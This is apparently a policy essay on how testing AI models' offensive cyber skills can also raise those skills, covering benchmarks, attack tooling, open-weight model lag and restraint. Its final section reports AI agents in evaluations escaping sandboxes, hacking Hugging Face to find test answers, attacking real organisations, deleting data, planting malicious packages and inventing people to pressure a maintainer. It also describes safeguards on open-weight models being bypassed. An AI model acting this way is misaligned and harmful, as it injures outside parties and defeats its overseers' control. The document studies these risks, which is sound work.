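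Xiaomi also tried to improve on how CyberGym marks answers. CyberGym accepts an input if it crashes the flawed version of a program but not the repaired one. If the repair was incomplete, a correct answer can crash both versions, so CyberGym rejects it. An unrelated change between the versions can also alter the verdict. A few such errors would only slightly distort a test score, but in training they would reward the model for the wrong behaviour. Xiaomi instead checks whether the type and location of the crash match the original bug report. It also gives the model a compiled copy of the program to experiment on, which CyberGym does not.

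Both of Xiaomi's models improved steadily on the company's own cyber benchmark during training. This is the clearest public case of a developer training a general model on offensive tasks and tracking the results with an offensive benchmark. It is weaker evidence of how much the models' skill grew, because Xiaomi designed both the training tasks and the benchmark, and the two may be similar. It also doesn't show that the improvement depended on CyberGym. CyberGym's tasks come from OSS-Fuzz, so Xiaomi could have found the bugs there, though without CyberGym the company would have had no existing design to correct.

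TarantuBench-v2 is a recent benchmark of ten thousand AI-generated web applications, each with one flaw. Its developer offers it both for evaluating new models and for training existing ones to be better at cyber tasks. Its size helps with both, because testers need new tasks when models may have seen the old ones, and training needs a great many tasks. Its protection against cheating also helps with both. An application releases its secret string only after the model has completed certain steps of the intended attack. This makes it harder to earn a high score or a training reward by a shortcut, though it doesn't guarantee that the model used the intended technique.

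The developer acknowledges that the two aims seem to conflict, but argues that security tools generally do more good than harm when everyone has them. It is still unknown whether TarantuBench-v2 works as training material, because the developer has not had the money to train a model on it and check whether the skill carries over to other tests.

None of these people had promised not to improve offensive skill. There is no public case of a developer that said it would not train on cyber tasks and then trained on its own tests. But a developer that made such a promise and still measured these skills would already have the tests, and training on them would take much less effort than creating training material from scratch.

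### Testers build better tools for attack

To find the most a model can do, testers write prompts and software to help it. They end up with both a score and tools that make the model better at cyberattacks. The tools don't change the model, so a developer can build them and still truthfully say it has not trained the model for this capability.

Good tools can matter more than the model. The survey *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* gives results for Incalmo, the Carnegie Mellon toolkit that Anthropic left out when it tested Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4, an older model, captured important data in 3 of 40 simulated networks with the best earlier system and in 37 with Incalmo. On a set of ten networks, each of ten models succeeded in at least six with Incalmo and in none with the earlier system. An attacker with this toolkit would need the best model much less.

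A small budget can also be enough to improve a model's offensive capabilities substantially. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker could improve an open-weight model with little computing and no outside help. They tried five kinds of change, from allowing more attempts to training the model on its own successes, and tested the results on 36 challenges from a competition for high-school students. The original system solved 58% of the challenges at the first attempt. With less than $36 of computing, the researchers raised its performance by more than 40% relative to that baseline.

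Some of this gain comes from retries, since the baseline counts one attempt and the best results allow several. Retrying is realistic if the attacker has a copy of the target to practise on, but less realistic against a live system that locks an account after a few failures. Wei and colleagues treat the two situations separately. Training gave a further gain that does not depend on retries, as the model did better on challenges it had not trained on after being trained on only 33 of its own successful attempts.

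Anthropic saw a similar effect from extra attempts. Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9% of the flaws under the $2-per-flaw limit that CyberGym's public leaderboard uses, and 66.7% with 30 attempts at each flaw, which cost about $45 per flaw.

Wei and colleagues conclude that testers should make the same improvements an attacker could make, because otherwise they will underestimate the risk. Following this advice makes the score more accurate, but it also means that careful testers will build better attack tools than careless testers. The consequences depend on whether testers share those tools. Wei and colleagues published their code so that other researchers can check the results, but anyone else can also use the improvements.

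### Publication shows rivals where to push

A rival can learn from a published result that something is possible and what score it has to beat. If the publication explains why models fail, the rival can also learn what to fix.

There are public examples of people using results this way. When Sonnet 4 was the strongest model on CyberGym's public leaderboard, every developer could see the score to beat, and Anthropic later announced that Sonnet 4.5 had set a new record under the same cost limit. Incalmo's designers first studied why earlier systems failed. According to *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, they found that 47% to 90% of those systems' commands were irrelevant to the attack. They then designed Incalmo to correct the faults they found, with the results described above.

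Detailed solutions can help even more than scores. Zhuo and colleagues collected thousands of public write-ups explaining how people had solved capture-the-flag challenges, and gave their models the matching ones as hints. The hints raised the models' success rate by up to 64% in relative terms, which gave the researchers more successful attempts to train on. Most of the write-ups were meant to help other players learn, and their writers had no reason to expect that a model would learn from them too.

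It is harder to show that one large developer's results have influenced another's. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos Preview could write browser exploits, and by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench. The announcement may have encouraged OpenAI, since spending money on a capability is easier to justify once developers know a model can have it. But OpenAI had been strengthening its models for defensive work since at least December 2025, and general progress might have taken Astra just as far. Only someone inside OpenAI could say whether Anthropic's results changed its plans.

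### When measuring means improving

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so a test of the released version would not show what an attacker could turn it into. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, it therefore fine-tuned copies to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

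The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained the cyber copy with reinforcement learning on 264 capture-the-flag challenges at high-school, university and unclassified levels. The model had a command line, standard attack tools and a web browser, but the researchers blocked websites that contained solutions.

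The researchers used Cybench for early stopping, which means checking a model on separate tasks during training to decide when to stop. This is the choice between versions described above, made deliberately and with an offensive score. For the final result, they used professional-level challenges that had played no part in training, along with five small cyber ranges. Reporting the Cybench score instead would have meant reporting the number they had used to pick the model.

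After the training, the model's score on the professional challenges was only slightly higher, and the difference could have been chance. The score stayed below that of o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had placed under its High threshold for cyber capability. Every model scored zero on the ranges unless it got hints. Wallace and colleagues tried several other methods, and none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them.

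They think this was because the model's main weaknesses had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, had trouble with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on general multi-step work, so a few hundred hacking exercises added little. The model also never refused the cyber tasks, whereas much of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals.

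The study comes close to isolating the effect of targeted training because it compares the same model before and after. It has no control copy that received an equal amount of unrelated training, but the gain was so small that this hardly matters. For this model and this amount of practice, targeted training made very little difference.

Other models gained more from training. Zhuo and colleagues' models improved by several points after learning from only 486 records, perhaps because the models had more to learn and because stronger models had produced some of the records. Xiaomi trained on a far larger scale, and its cyber scores rose throughout. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training set was small and contained no real zero-days. Their result is therefore weak evidence about what a developer could achieve with tens of thousands of realistic tasks, or with a model that is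 already good at long projects.

OpenAI did not release the trained copies. The researchers only outlined their methods, but they published the scores and the reasons for the model's failures. The test served its purpose, since the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. It also carried less risk because the training mostly failed. If a company succeeds at the same training with a much stronger model, it will have created an attack model that it must protect from theft and from careless use by its own staff.

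### Whether safety benchmarks speed up capabilities

The concern about offensive tests is part of a wider argument that work on AI safety can advance the abilities it is meant to make safe. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) studies one version of this problem by testing whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety instead measure how capable a model is.

The researchers first gave each of several dozen language models a general capability score, using a statistical method that finds the single dimension along which the models' results on ordinary benchmarks differ most. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score. The correlation was 82% for a benchmark of moral knowledge and 81% for a benchmark for avoiding common misconceptions. Some other benchmarks measured something other than general capability. A test of sycophancy, the habit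 of telling users what they want to hear, had a correlation of −67%, meaning that more capable models tended to do worse.

If scores on a safety benchmark closely track capability, a company can train a larger model and present its higher score as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They also warn that researchers who work on such a benchmark may in effect be doing ordinary capability research. Their correlations support the first claim well but do not show that any benchmark sped up capability progress, because a benchmark can track capability without influencing it.

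Offensive cyber tests are different because nobody presents a high score as proof that a model is safe. A company that calls Mythos Preview's exploits alarming has not mistaken danger for progress. But companies can make that mistake when they describe the same score as a defensive achievement. First place on CyberGym shows that a model is good at reproducing flaws. The score doesn't measure who uses the model or how quickly people fix the flaws it finds, and whether the model helps defenders more than attackers depends on both.

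A developer could use the same method to calculate the correlation between general quality and the cyber score across its own versions. This is the r in the selection example when the cyber score has no weight. The figures in *Safetywashing* can't be used instead, because they come from models by many developers, which differ much more than versions of a single model. With its own figure, the developer could estimate how much ordinary selection should raise its cyber score. If the score rose more than that, the developer would have reason to ask what else had affected its choice of version.

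### Three replies

Defenders of measurement can point out that, if Anthropic's accounts are accurate, large gains such as those of Opus 5 came without targeted training. Anthropic also described its models' earlier hacking skills as a by-product of building generally useful assistants. If most of the capability comes from general progress anyway, the pressure that tests add through goals, selection or training material is a minor concern.

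The reply is strong for the most capable models, but it leaves open how much targeted training could add to their capabilities. *Cyber-Zero* (2025), a paper on training models for capture-the-flag challenges, describes "a critical gap where code-focused training fails to transfer to security domains". Opus 5 is good evidence that this gap no longer exists at the frontier. It may still exist for weaker models, which would gain most from a ready-made set of practice tasks.

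The reply also does not account for selection. A developer that never trained on a cyber task, but chose among versions of its model partly by their cyber scores, could still say that it had not trained for the capability. Some gains that look like by-products could have come from this kind of selection. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, and the calculation suggests the effect would be small, but a statement about training does not rule it out. The reply does not address attack tools or publication either, and these can help an attacker without changing the model.

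A second reply is that attackers could still find out what works and improve their tools if researchers stopped building tests. Wei and colleagues point out that attackers can usually tell whether an attack worked, because they either get into the system or do not. Criminals also have good reason to pay for many attempts, because a successful one can make them a lot of money.

This reply mostly answers the worry about tools, and part of the worry about training material, since anyone can download old software with known flaws and practise on it. But a published test saves attackers time. It comes with the flaws collected, the software set up and every attempt repeatable, whereas the defenders of a live target may notice the first failed attempt and shut the attacker out. The reply does not address the worries about goals and selection, because those concern the developer's own decisions,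 such as which version of a model to release, and an attacker's measurements have no effect on them.

The last reply is that defenders need the same tests. A company with hundreds of known flaws in its software must decide which to repair first, and *ExploitGym* (2026) argues that trying to exploit them helps to judge how serious they are and whether a protection works. In its tests, the number of flaws that Mythos Preview exploited fell from 157 to 45 when the testers switched on the software's standard defences. This result helps anyone deciding whether to keep those defences, and getting it required a model that attacks well and a test that counts its successes.

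*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) goes much further, arguing that attackers will automate their work whatever defenders do. Defenders should therefore train AI systems to attack in controlled environments, so they can learn what attacks to expect. On this view, tests that also serve as training material are welcome, and so are better attack tools, as long as defenders have them first.

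Unlike the other replies, this one rests on the claim that measuring can improve offensive capability and that the improvement is worth having. It therefore answers the objections about training material and tools, and perhaps the one about making the score a goal, for a developer that has decided to build a model for defenders. It is a much weaker answer to the objection about publication, because attackers can read the results on the same day as defenders. It is also awkward for a developer that abstains from targeted training, because anyone who fully accepts it has little reason to abstain. Such a developer needs to claim only that defenders should know what attackers will soon be able to do, and it can tell them that without trying to raise the score.

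## Whether other states' open-weight models make restraint pointless

A developer can leave cyber tasks out of its own training, but it doesn't control other developers' models. Attackers can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and several of the strongest come from Chinese companies.

The argument against restraint goes like this:

1. Open-weight models from other states, chiefly China, are approaching the offensive cyber capability of the best closed models, which run only on systems their developers control.
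2. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.
3. Attackers will therefore get the capability whatever any one developer does.
4. Defenders need the capability too, and a developer that abstains does not supply it.
5. One developer's abstention therefore changes little for attackers and leaves defenders worse off.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, a February 2026 paper by Terry Yue Zhuo, Yangruibo Ding and two other researchers, makes most of this argument, but about open-weight models in general rather than Chinese ones. In the newsletter essay *The Attack, the Defender and the Same AI Capability*, fdaudens, a former Hugging Face employee, raises the international version. He or she asks whether an American company's restriction made the world safer or mostly kept good tools from defenders,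 if a Chinese company later gives everyone what was restricted.

### The argument for teaching models to attack

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues have in mind a skilled criminal who wants money and is short of labour, not a state. A tailored attack used to take so much expert work that it paid only against valuable targets. A small firm with unusual, badly maintained software was fairly safe because nobody would spend weeks on it. An AI agent makes each attempt cheap, so even a low success rate can be profitable:

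cost per successful attack = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

Suppose a weak model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 1% of the time, while a strong one costs $85 and succeeds 20% of the time. A successful attack then costs an average of $100 with the weak model and $425 with the strong one. A criminal would choose the weak model for any target where many failed attempts are acceptable.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that a long run on a cyber range cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On short tasks that both models solved every time, the cost was $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could get about 45 solutions from V4-Pro for the price of one from Opus 4.5.

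Zhuo, Ding and colleagues then argue that the usual protections fail against this criminal. Filtering attacks out of the training data leaves the model with the general reasoning that produces new ones. A little further training can undo a model's refusals. Output filters work only while the developer runs the model, and restricting access to it stops helping once people can download a similar one.

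They propose that researchers build benchmarks for every stage of an attack, including stages that existing tests miss, such as combining several exploits and controlling a machine after the break-in. They also propose that developers train models to attack in cyber ranges, instead of relying on prompts and tools to steer an ordinary model. These models should never leave audited, isolated ranges. Developers would turn the models' successful attacks into patches, regression tests and training material for separate defensive models, which they could release.

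Zhuo, Ding and colleagues argue against abstaining from training, but their last proposal is that each model's measured ability should determine where it may run and who may have it. So even on their view, a developer should test its models and restrict the most dangerous ones.

Their plan also depends on ranges that can contain the models, which is hard to achieve. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026. The defensive models must also be safe to release, which is hard because the skills used to repair flaws overlap with those used to exploit them. The researchers acknowledge that keeping such skills in responsible hands would be a significant challenge.

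### How far behind the open-weight models are

The argument that restraint is pointless because attackers will get the capability anyway depends on how soon they will get it. The usual measure is the lag between the release of a closed model and that of an open-weight model that performs about as well.

AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short cyber tasks, it performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the network, it did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. Sonnet 4.5 was not at the frontier even when it was new, so V4-Pro was probably more than seven months behind there. AISI puts less weight on the network results because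 it has only a few ranges.

Other measurements of models from the first half of 2026 gave similar results. Lyptus Research estimated from 291 tasks that open models lag by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 similar in cyber capability to Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before GLM-5.2 came out.

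Z.ai launched a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. CAISI's parent agency estimated that it was around four months behind leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry reports a lag of six to seven months on Epoch AI's cyber index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Source of the estimate | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
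|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Releases from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Lyptus Research | Open models generally | About 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI's parent agency | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

A single figure for the lag between open-weight and closed models can hide large differences between skills. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was close behind at attacking a weak network but much further behind at writing browser exploits. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives no lag in months, but reports that K3 finished The Last Ones, the network test, in one of ten attempts, only about three months after Mythos Preview became the first closed model to finish it. On ExploitBench,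 the browser test, K3 did not run its own code on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable US models did so on 20 of them on average.

GLM-5.3 then nearly matched Mythos Preview at the harder skill of building complete exploits. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built them in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Given public information about two known flaws, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 built a working Chrome exploit in eight hours, at a cost of $20.40 and with 20 minutes of a person's attention.

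In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's account of these tests, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" outside Anthropic's control. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and may benefit if people worry about open-weight models, but the US government's estimate of a four-month lag supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI estimates a longer lag, which would put GLM-5.3 closer to the closed models of January or February than to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's index covers more tests, so GLM-5.3 may be unusually good at the one Anthropic ran.

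Meanwhile, the closed models have improved again. GLM-5.3 had 50 successes on ExploitBench, about half as many as Opus 5's 99, though the set-ups may not have been comparable. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical set.

If a lag of four to seven months also applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, an open-weight equivalent would appear between January and early April 2027. These dates are only a rough guide. AISI warned that its estimate of the lag could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps in closed models, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) made the same point about Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol. The single case of GLM-5.3 suggests that a jump doesn't always delay open-weight models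 by much. By December 1, AISI had published results on Zero Energy, its hardest range, only for OpenAI's models, so nobody knows how an open-weight model would do there.

### Why the lag could be shorter or longer than it looks

Attackers may be closer to the frontier than these figures suggest. AISI made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' full capabilities. An attacker could improve such a model considerably, as Wei and colleagues did for less than $36.

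Testers also compare open-weight models with closed models that have their safeguards switched off, which most criminals can't get. If the safeguards hold, those criminals must choose between GLM-5.3 and a version of Opus 5 that refuses to write exploits, and GLM-5.3 may already be the better tool.

In other ways the figures may make the lag look too short. They count from a closed model's public release or announcement, but Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks by then. Public tests can also overstate the ability of a model that has seen the answers. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, which let it reach correct answers without doing the intended work. And if open-weight models trail most at long attacks on networks, the most worrying ability, an average over short tasks understates how far behind they are on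 it.

The difference in ability between open and closed models depends on the rate of progress as well as the lag in months. Lyptus Research found that offensive capability doubles every 5.7 months, which happens to equal the lag it found. Open models would therefore handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models can at the same success rate. If progress sped up and the lag stayed the same, the difference would grow.

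There is less doubt that attackers can get past an open-weight model's safeguards. V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, and AISI got around this by asking again. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Kumari reports that they also edited GLM-5.3's parameters to weaken its refusals, and that the model could still do most of its normal work. Even if Z.ai built better refusals into its next model, it couldn't withdraw the copies of GLM-5.3 that people already have.

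### What the lag means for each decision

None of this is a reason to stop testing. Without tests of both open and closed models, developers would not know how large the lag is or whether Chinese models are closing it. The results also show defenders what an open-weight model may be able to do a few months later, which is a reason to publish them.

The argument that other states' open-weight models make restraint pointless is stronger against restricting release than against measurement. If everyone will soon have a capability, restricting release can only delay its spread. This delay, the preparation window, lasts from when the capability first appears in a restricted model until it appears in a model anyone can download. How much the delay helps depends on what defenders do during it.

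Suppose attackers who get a new model cause harm at a rate of 10 units a month, and this rate halves every six months as defenders patch the flaws the model can exploit. After t months the rate is 10 × 2^(−t/6). Adding this up over all future months gives:

total harm = 10 × 6 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 87 units

Now suppose the developer gives the model only to defenders, and an equivalent open-weight model appears six months later. If defenders patch at the same rate during those months, attackers start at 5 units of harm a month instead of 10, and the total falls from 87 units to about 43. If nobody patches during the delay, attackers start at 10 and still cause 87 units, but six months later.

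| Months before attackers get the capability | What defenders do in that time | Monthly harm at the start | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | 87 |
| 6 | Patch at the full rate | 5 | 43 |
| 6 | Patch half as fast | 7.1 | 61 |
| 6 | Nothing | 10 | 87, six months later |
| 4 | Patch at the full rate | 6.3 | 55 |
| 7 | Patch at the full rate | 4.5 | 39 |

Together, the last two rows cover AISI's range for the lag. With a four-month lag, defenders who use the window well still prevent more than a third of the harm, so restricted release is far from pointless even when the lag is short. But defenders lose slightly more by working half as fast for six months than by having four months instead of seven.

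These numbers are invented, and real patching is messier. New software brings new flaws, and a patch protects only the people who install it.

Abstaining from training does worse in this calculation, because a developer that never builds a capability can't share it with defenders. If defenders without the model patch half as fast, and the open-weight equivalent still arrives after six months, the total is 61 units instead of 43. To bring the total back to 43, abstention would have to keep the capability from attackers for twelve months instead of six, which it could do only if other developers would be much slower without the abstaining company's work.

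However, the argument against restraint depends on attackers, but not defenders, being able to easily replace what one developer withholds. If other companies offer similar models to defenders, one company's abstention does them little harm, for the same reason that it does little to stop attackers. Abstention clearly hurts defenders only when the substitutes are worse for them than for criminals, as Hugging Face found. A company can also abstain with one model and serve defenders with another, as Anthropic does with Opus 5 and the Mythos line.

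### "Someone else will do it"

People have long excused harmful work by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a well-known example in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist, objects to chemical and biological weapons but can get a job developing them. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take it. Refusing looks like a mistake if only the consequences count, yet many people feel that George would be responsible for his own work in a way that he isn't for the other chemist's.

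Even if only consequences matter, the excuse that a rival would eventually have released a similar model covers only the harm that would have happened anyway. A developer that releases its model sooner than the rival would have causes additional harm in the meantime. In the example, a company that releases open weights six months before anyone else would have, instead of letting defenders use those months, adds about 43 units of harm.

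The excuse that others will do it anyway can also become true because companies act on it. Three companies might each prefer that nobody trained models to write exploits but expect the other two to do it. All three would then go ahead, and each could point to the others as proof that it was right. A race can start this way among companies that didn't want one. Any of them could weaken the others' reason for going ahead by visibly holding back, though this won't sway a competitor that wants the capability for its own sake.

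The Chinese developer Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it would delay the public release of the weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Z.ai spent the time on safety evaluation with vetted security partners, and contrasts the temporary delay with OpenAI's and Anthropic's lasting registration requirements. In the example, a two-week delay would prevent 4 or 5 of the 87 units if defenders used it fully. That reduction is small, but the delay shows that a developer in another state can choose to wait. It is unclear whether Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview influenced Z.ai's choice.

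### Whether leading models speed up the followers

The excuse is weaker still if the company making it helps its rivals catch up. This can happen through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Rivals that use distillation depend on the leader's model, so the leader is partly responsible for how soon they catch up.

Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable, The Decoder reports in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The Decoder points out that K3's results would fit the allegation. K3 did well on general benchmarks but scored only 32% on ExploitBench, where the leading US models averaged 76%. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so anyone copying Claude's answers would get plenty of programming but very little exploit writing.

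Epoch AI's figures for all open-weight models are also consistent with this. Since January 2026, the best of them have been an average of four months behind on its index of general capability, compared with six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on its cyber index. Other things could explain the difference, including the sudden jump in closed models' cyber skills that spring.

If the explanation is right, it supports safeguards and restricted release more than abstention. Rivals can copy only the answers they can get, so a developer can train a model for approved defenders without giving imitators much to learn from, as long as its filters work and its partners are careful. But Anthropic announced Mythos Preview without releasing it to the public, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched it on ExploitBench about four months later. Either Z.ai found another way to copy the skill or, more simply, it didn't need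 to copy it. Xiaomi has openly trained its models on offensive tasks, and other companies could do the same.

### What defenders lose when hosted models refuse

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's security team had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, including real attack commands and exploit code. The team first tried leading commercial models through their developers' services. According to fdaudens, the filters misclassified the material as a request to help with an attack and blocked it. The team then used GLM-5.2, which it could run itself without sending passwords and other sensitive data to another company.

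This is good evidence that filters can block defenders when they most need help, but much weaker evidence that a developer must train its models harder for cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 was months behind the frontier and still completed the work, while the stronger models failed because of the restrictions on them. Approving security teams in advance would have met part of the need, although an organisation already under attack may have no time to apply.

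Access is also less certain outside the United States. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls later that month. A Canadian or European security team that relied on either model would have had good reason to keep a Chinese open-weight model as a backup.

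Some defenders already prefer such models for finding flaws. The security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open-weight models to win a three-month contest to find vulnerabilities in the live networks of banks, airlines and government agencies (Metz, *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI*).

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* contrasts this with the view of a critic, Papadatos, who calls it overstated and points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue is probably right about organisations with a security team like his own, but for the hospital, how quickly it can install a fix matters more than who has the best model.

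### Whether AI has helped attackers or defenders more so far

The evidence from the first months after Mythos Preview mostly suggests that defenders benefited more than attackers. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In July, Epoch AI expected that the strongest models had done more good than harm so far, probably because access to them was restricted. It cited the large increase in serious flaws that organisations had disclosed and patched.

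The release of GLM-5.3 tested what would happen without such restrictions. In April, some people predicted that a model like Mythos Preview would be disastrous in criminal hands. A few weeks after anyone could download GLM-5.3, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that releasing Mythos with open weights in April would have been more or less fine, leading to more attacks but no collapse.

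By the end of October, Lambert (2026) still largely stood by his view but now called himself nervous about it. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* describes "Black October", a rush of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities that strained emergency responders, followed by news of a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Disclosures are an ambiguous sign, since each one may mean that a defender found the flaw first. Cryptocurrency companies also suffered large thefts long before these models existed.

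In early December, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. The article does not name the models or describe the damage. The public record fits Lambert's account of more frequent attacks better than the predictions of disaster, but only a few months have passed, and victims don't always notice or report break-ins.

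Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) compared attack and defense more directly in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* by giving AI systems the same 209 known flaws to attack and to repair. An attack counted as successful if it triggered the flaw, and a repair if the program still built and the attack no longer worked.

| Model | Successful attacks (of 209) | Successful repairs (of 209) |
|---|---|---|
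| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

The two models that were stronger at attack did better at attack than at repair. GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly better at repair, but the difference could be due to chance. The researchers also used five software environments with flaws whose solutions were not public. Attack scores were higher in three of these environments and repair scores were higher in two. Repair scores were also higher in both sets of cryptographic tasks. In the five environments, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, scored 0.59 out of 1 for attack and Opus 5, a closed model, scored 0.60, so this small test shows no clear lag between them. The scoring rules for attack and repair differ, and the researchers chose software they knew well, so the results can't settle whether AI favours attackers or defenders in general.

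Repairs were also fragile. In each of 117 rounds, one AI agent changed the code and another, which could read the change, attacked it. The attacker won 115 rounds, though a repair that broke the program also counted as a win for the attacker. A separate analysis covered 524 periods in which a defence had stopped the original exploit, and in 92 of them another exploit still worked. If real repairs fail this often, harm will fall more slowly in the preparation window than the number of patches suggests. Defenders can find the remaining exploits by attacking their own repairs before shipping them, but they need a model that is good at attacking to do so.

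## How to measure without improving or causing harm

Anyone who runs a model that is good at cyberattacks, whether to check a repair or to measure its abilities, has to keep it away from other people's computers. In 2026, testers at OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI failed to do this.

### Accidents during tests

The largest accident was at OpenAI in July. Its agents, copies of a model that use tools to work through tasks, were attempting a test called ExploitGym with reduced safeguards. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that they had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over six days.

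According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. The break-in did not raise their scores. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed and were trying to pass an extra check that was not in OpenAI's version of the test.

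OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on July 30, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) added a fourth, from January. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but someone had left it open by mistake.

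The four incidents spanned seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the run that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model stopped when it identified its target as real, but when Anthropic replayed the run, the model usually continued.

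UK AISI gave the models it tested internet access because a human attacker would have it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of the first alert and found no resulting harm.

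AISI and Anthropic published follow-up studies of this accident on October 23. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model kept attacking even when AISI told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 launched the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so 0% to 13% of the time.

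It is hard to say how common such accidents are. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the roughly 141,000 runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate was about one in 12, but the two aren't directly comparable because AISI counted failed attempts and gave more than a third of its runs to Mythos 5. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, also checked its own tests and by the end of August had found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone outside the tests (METR, 2026).

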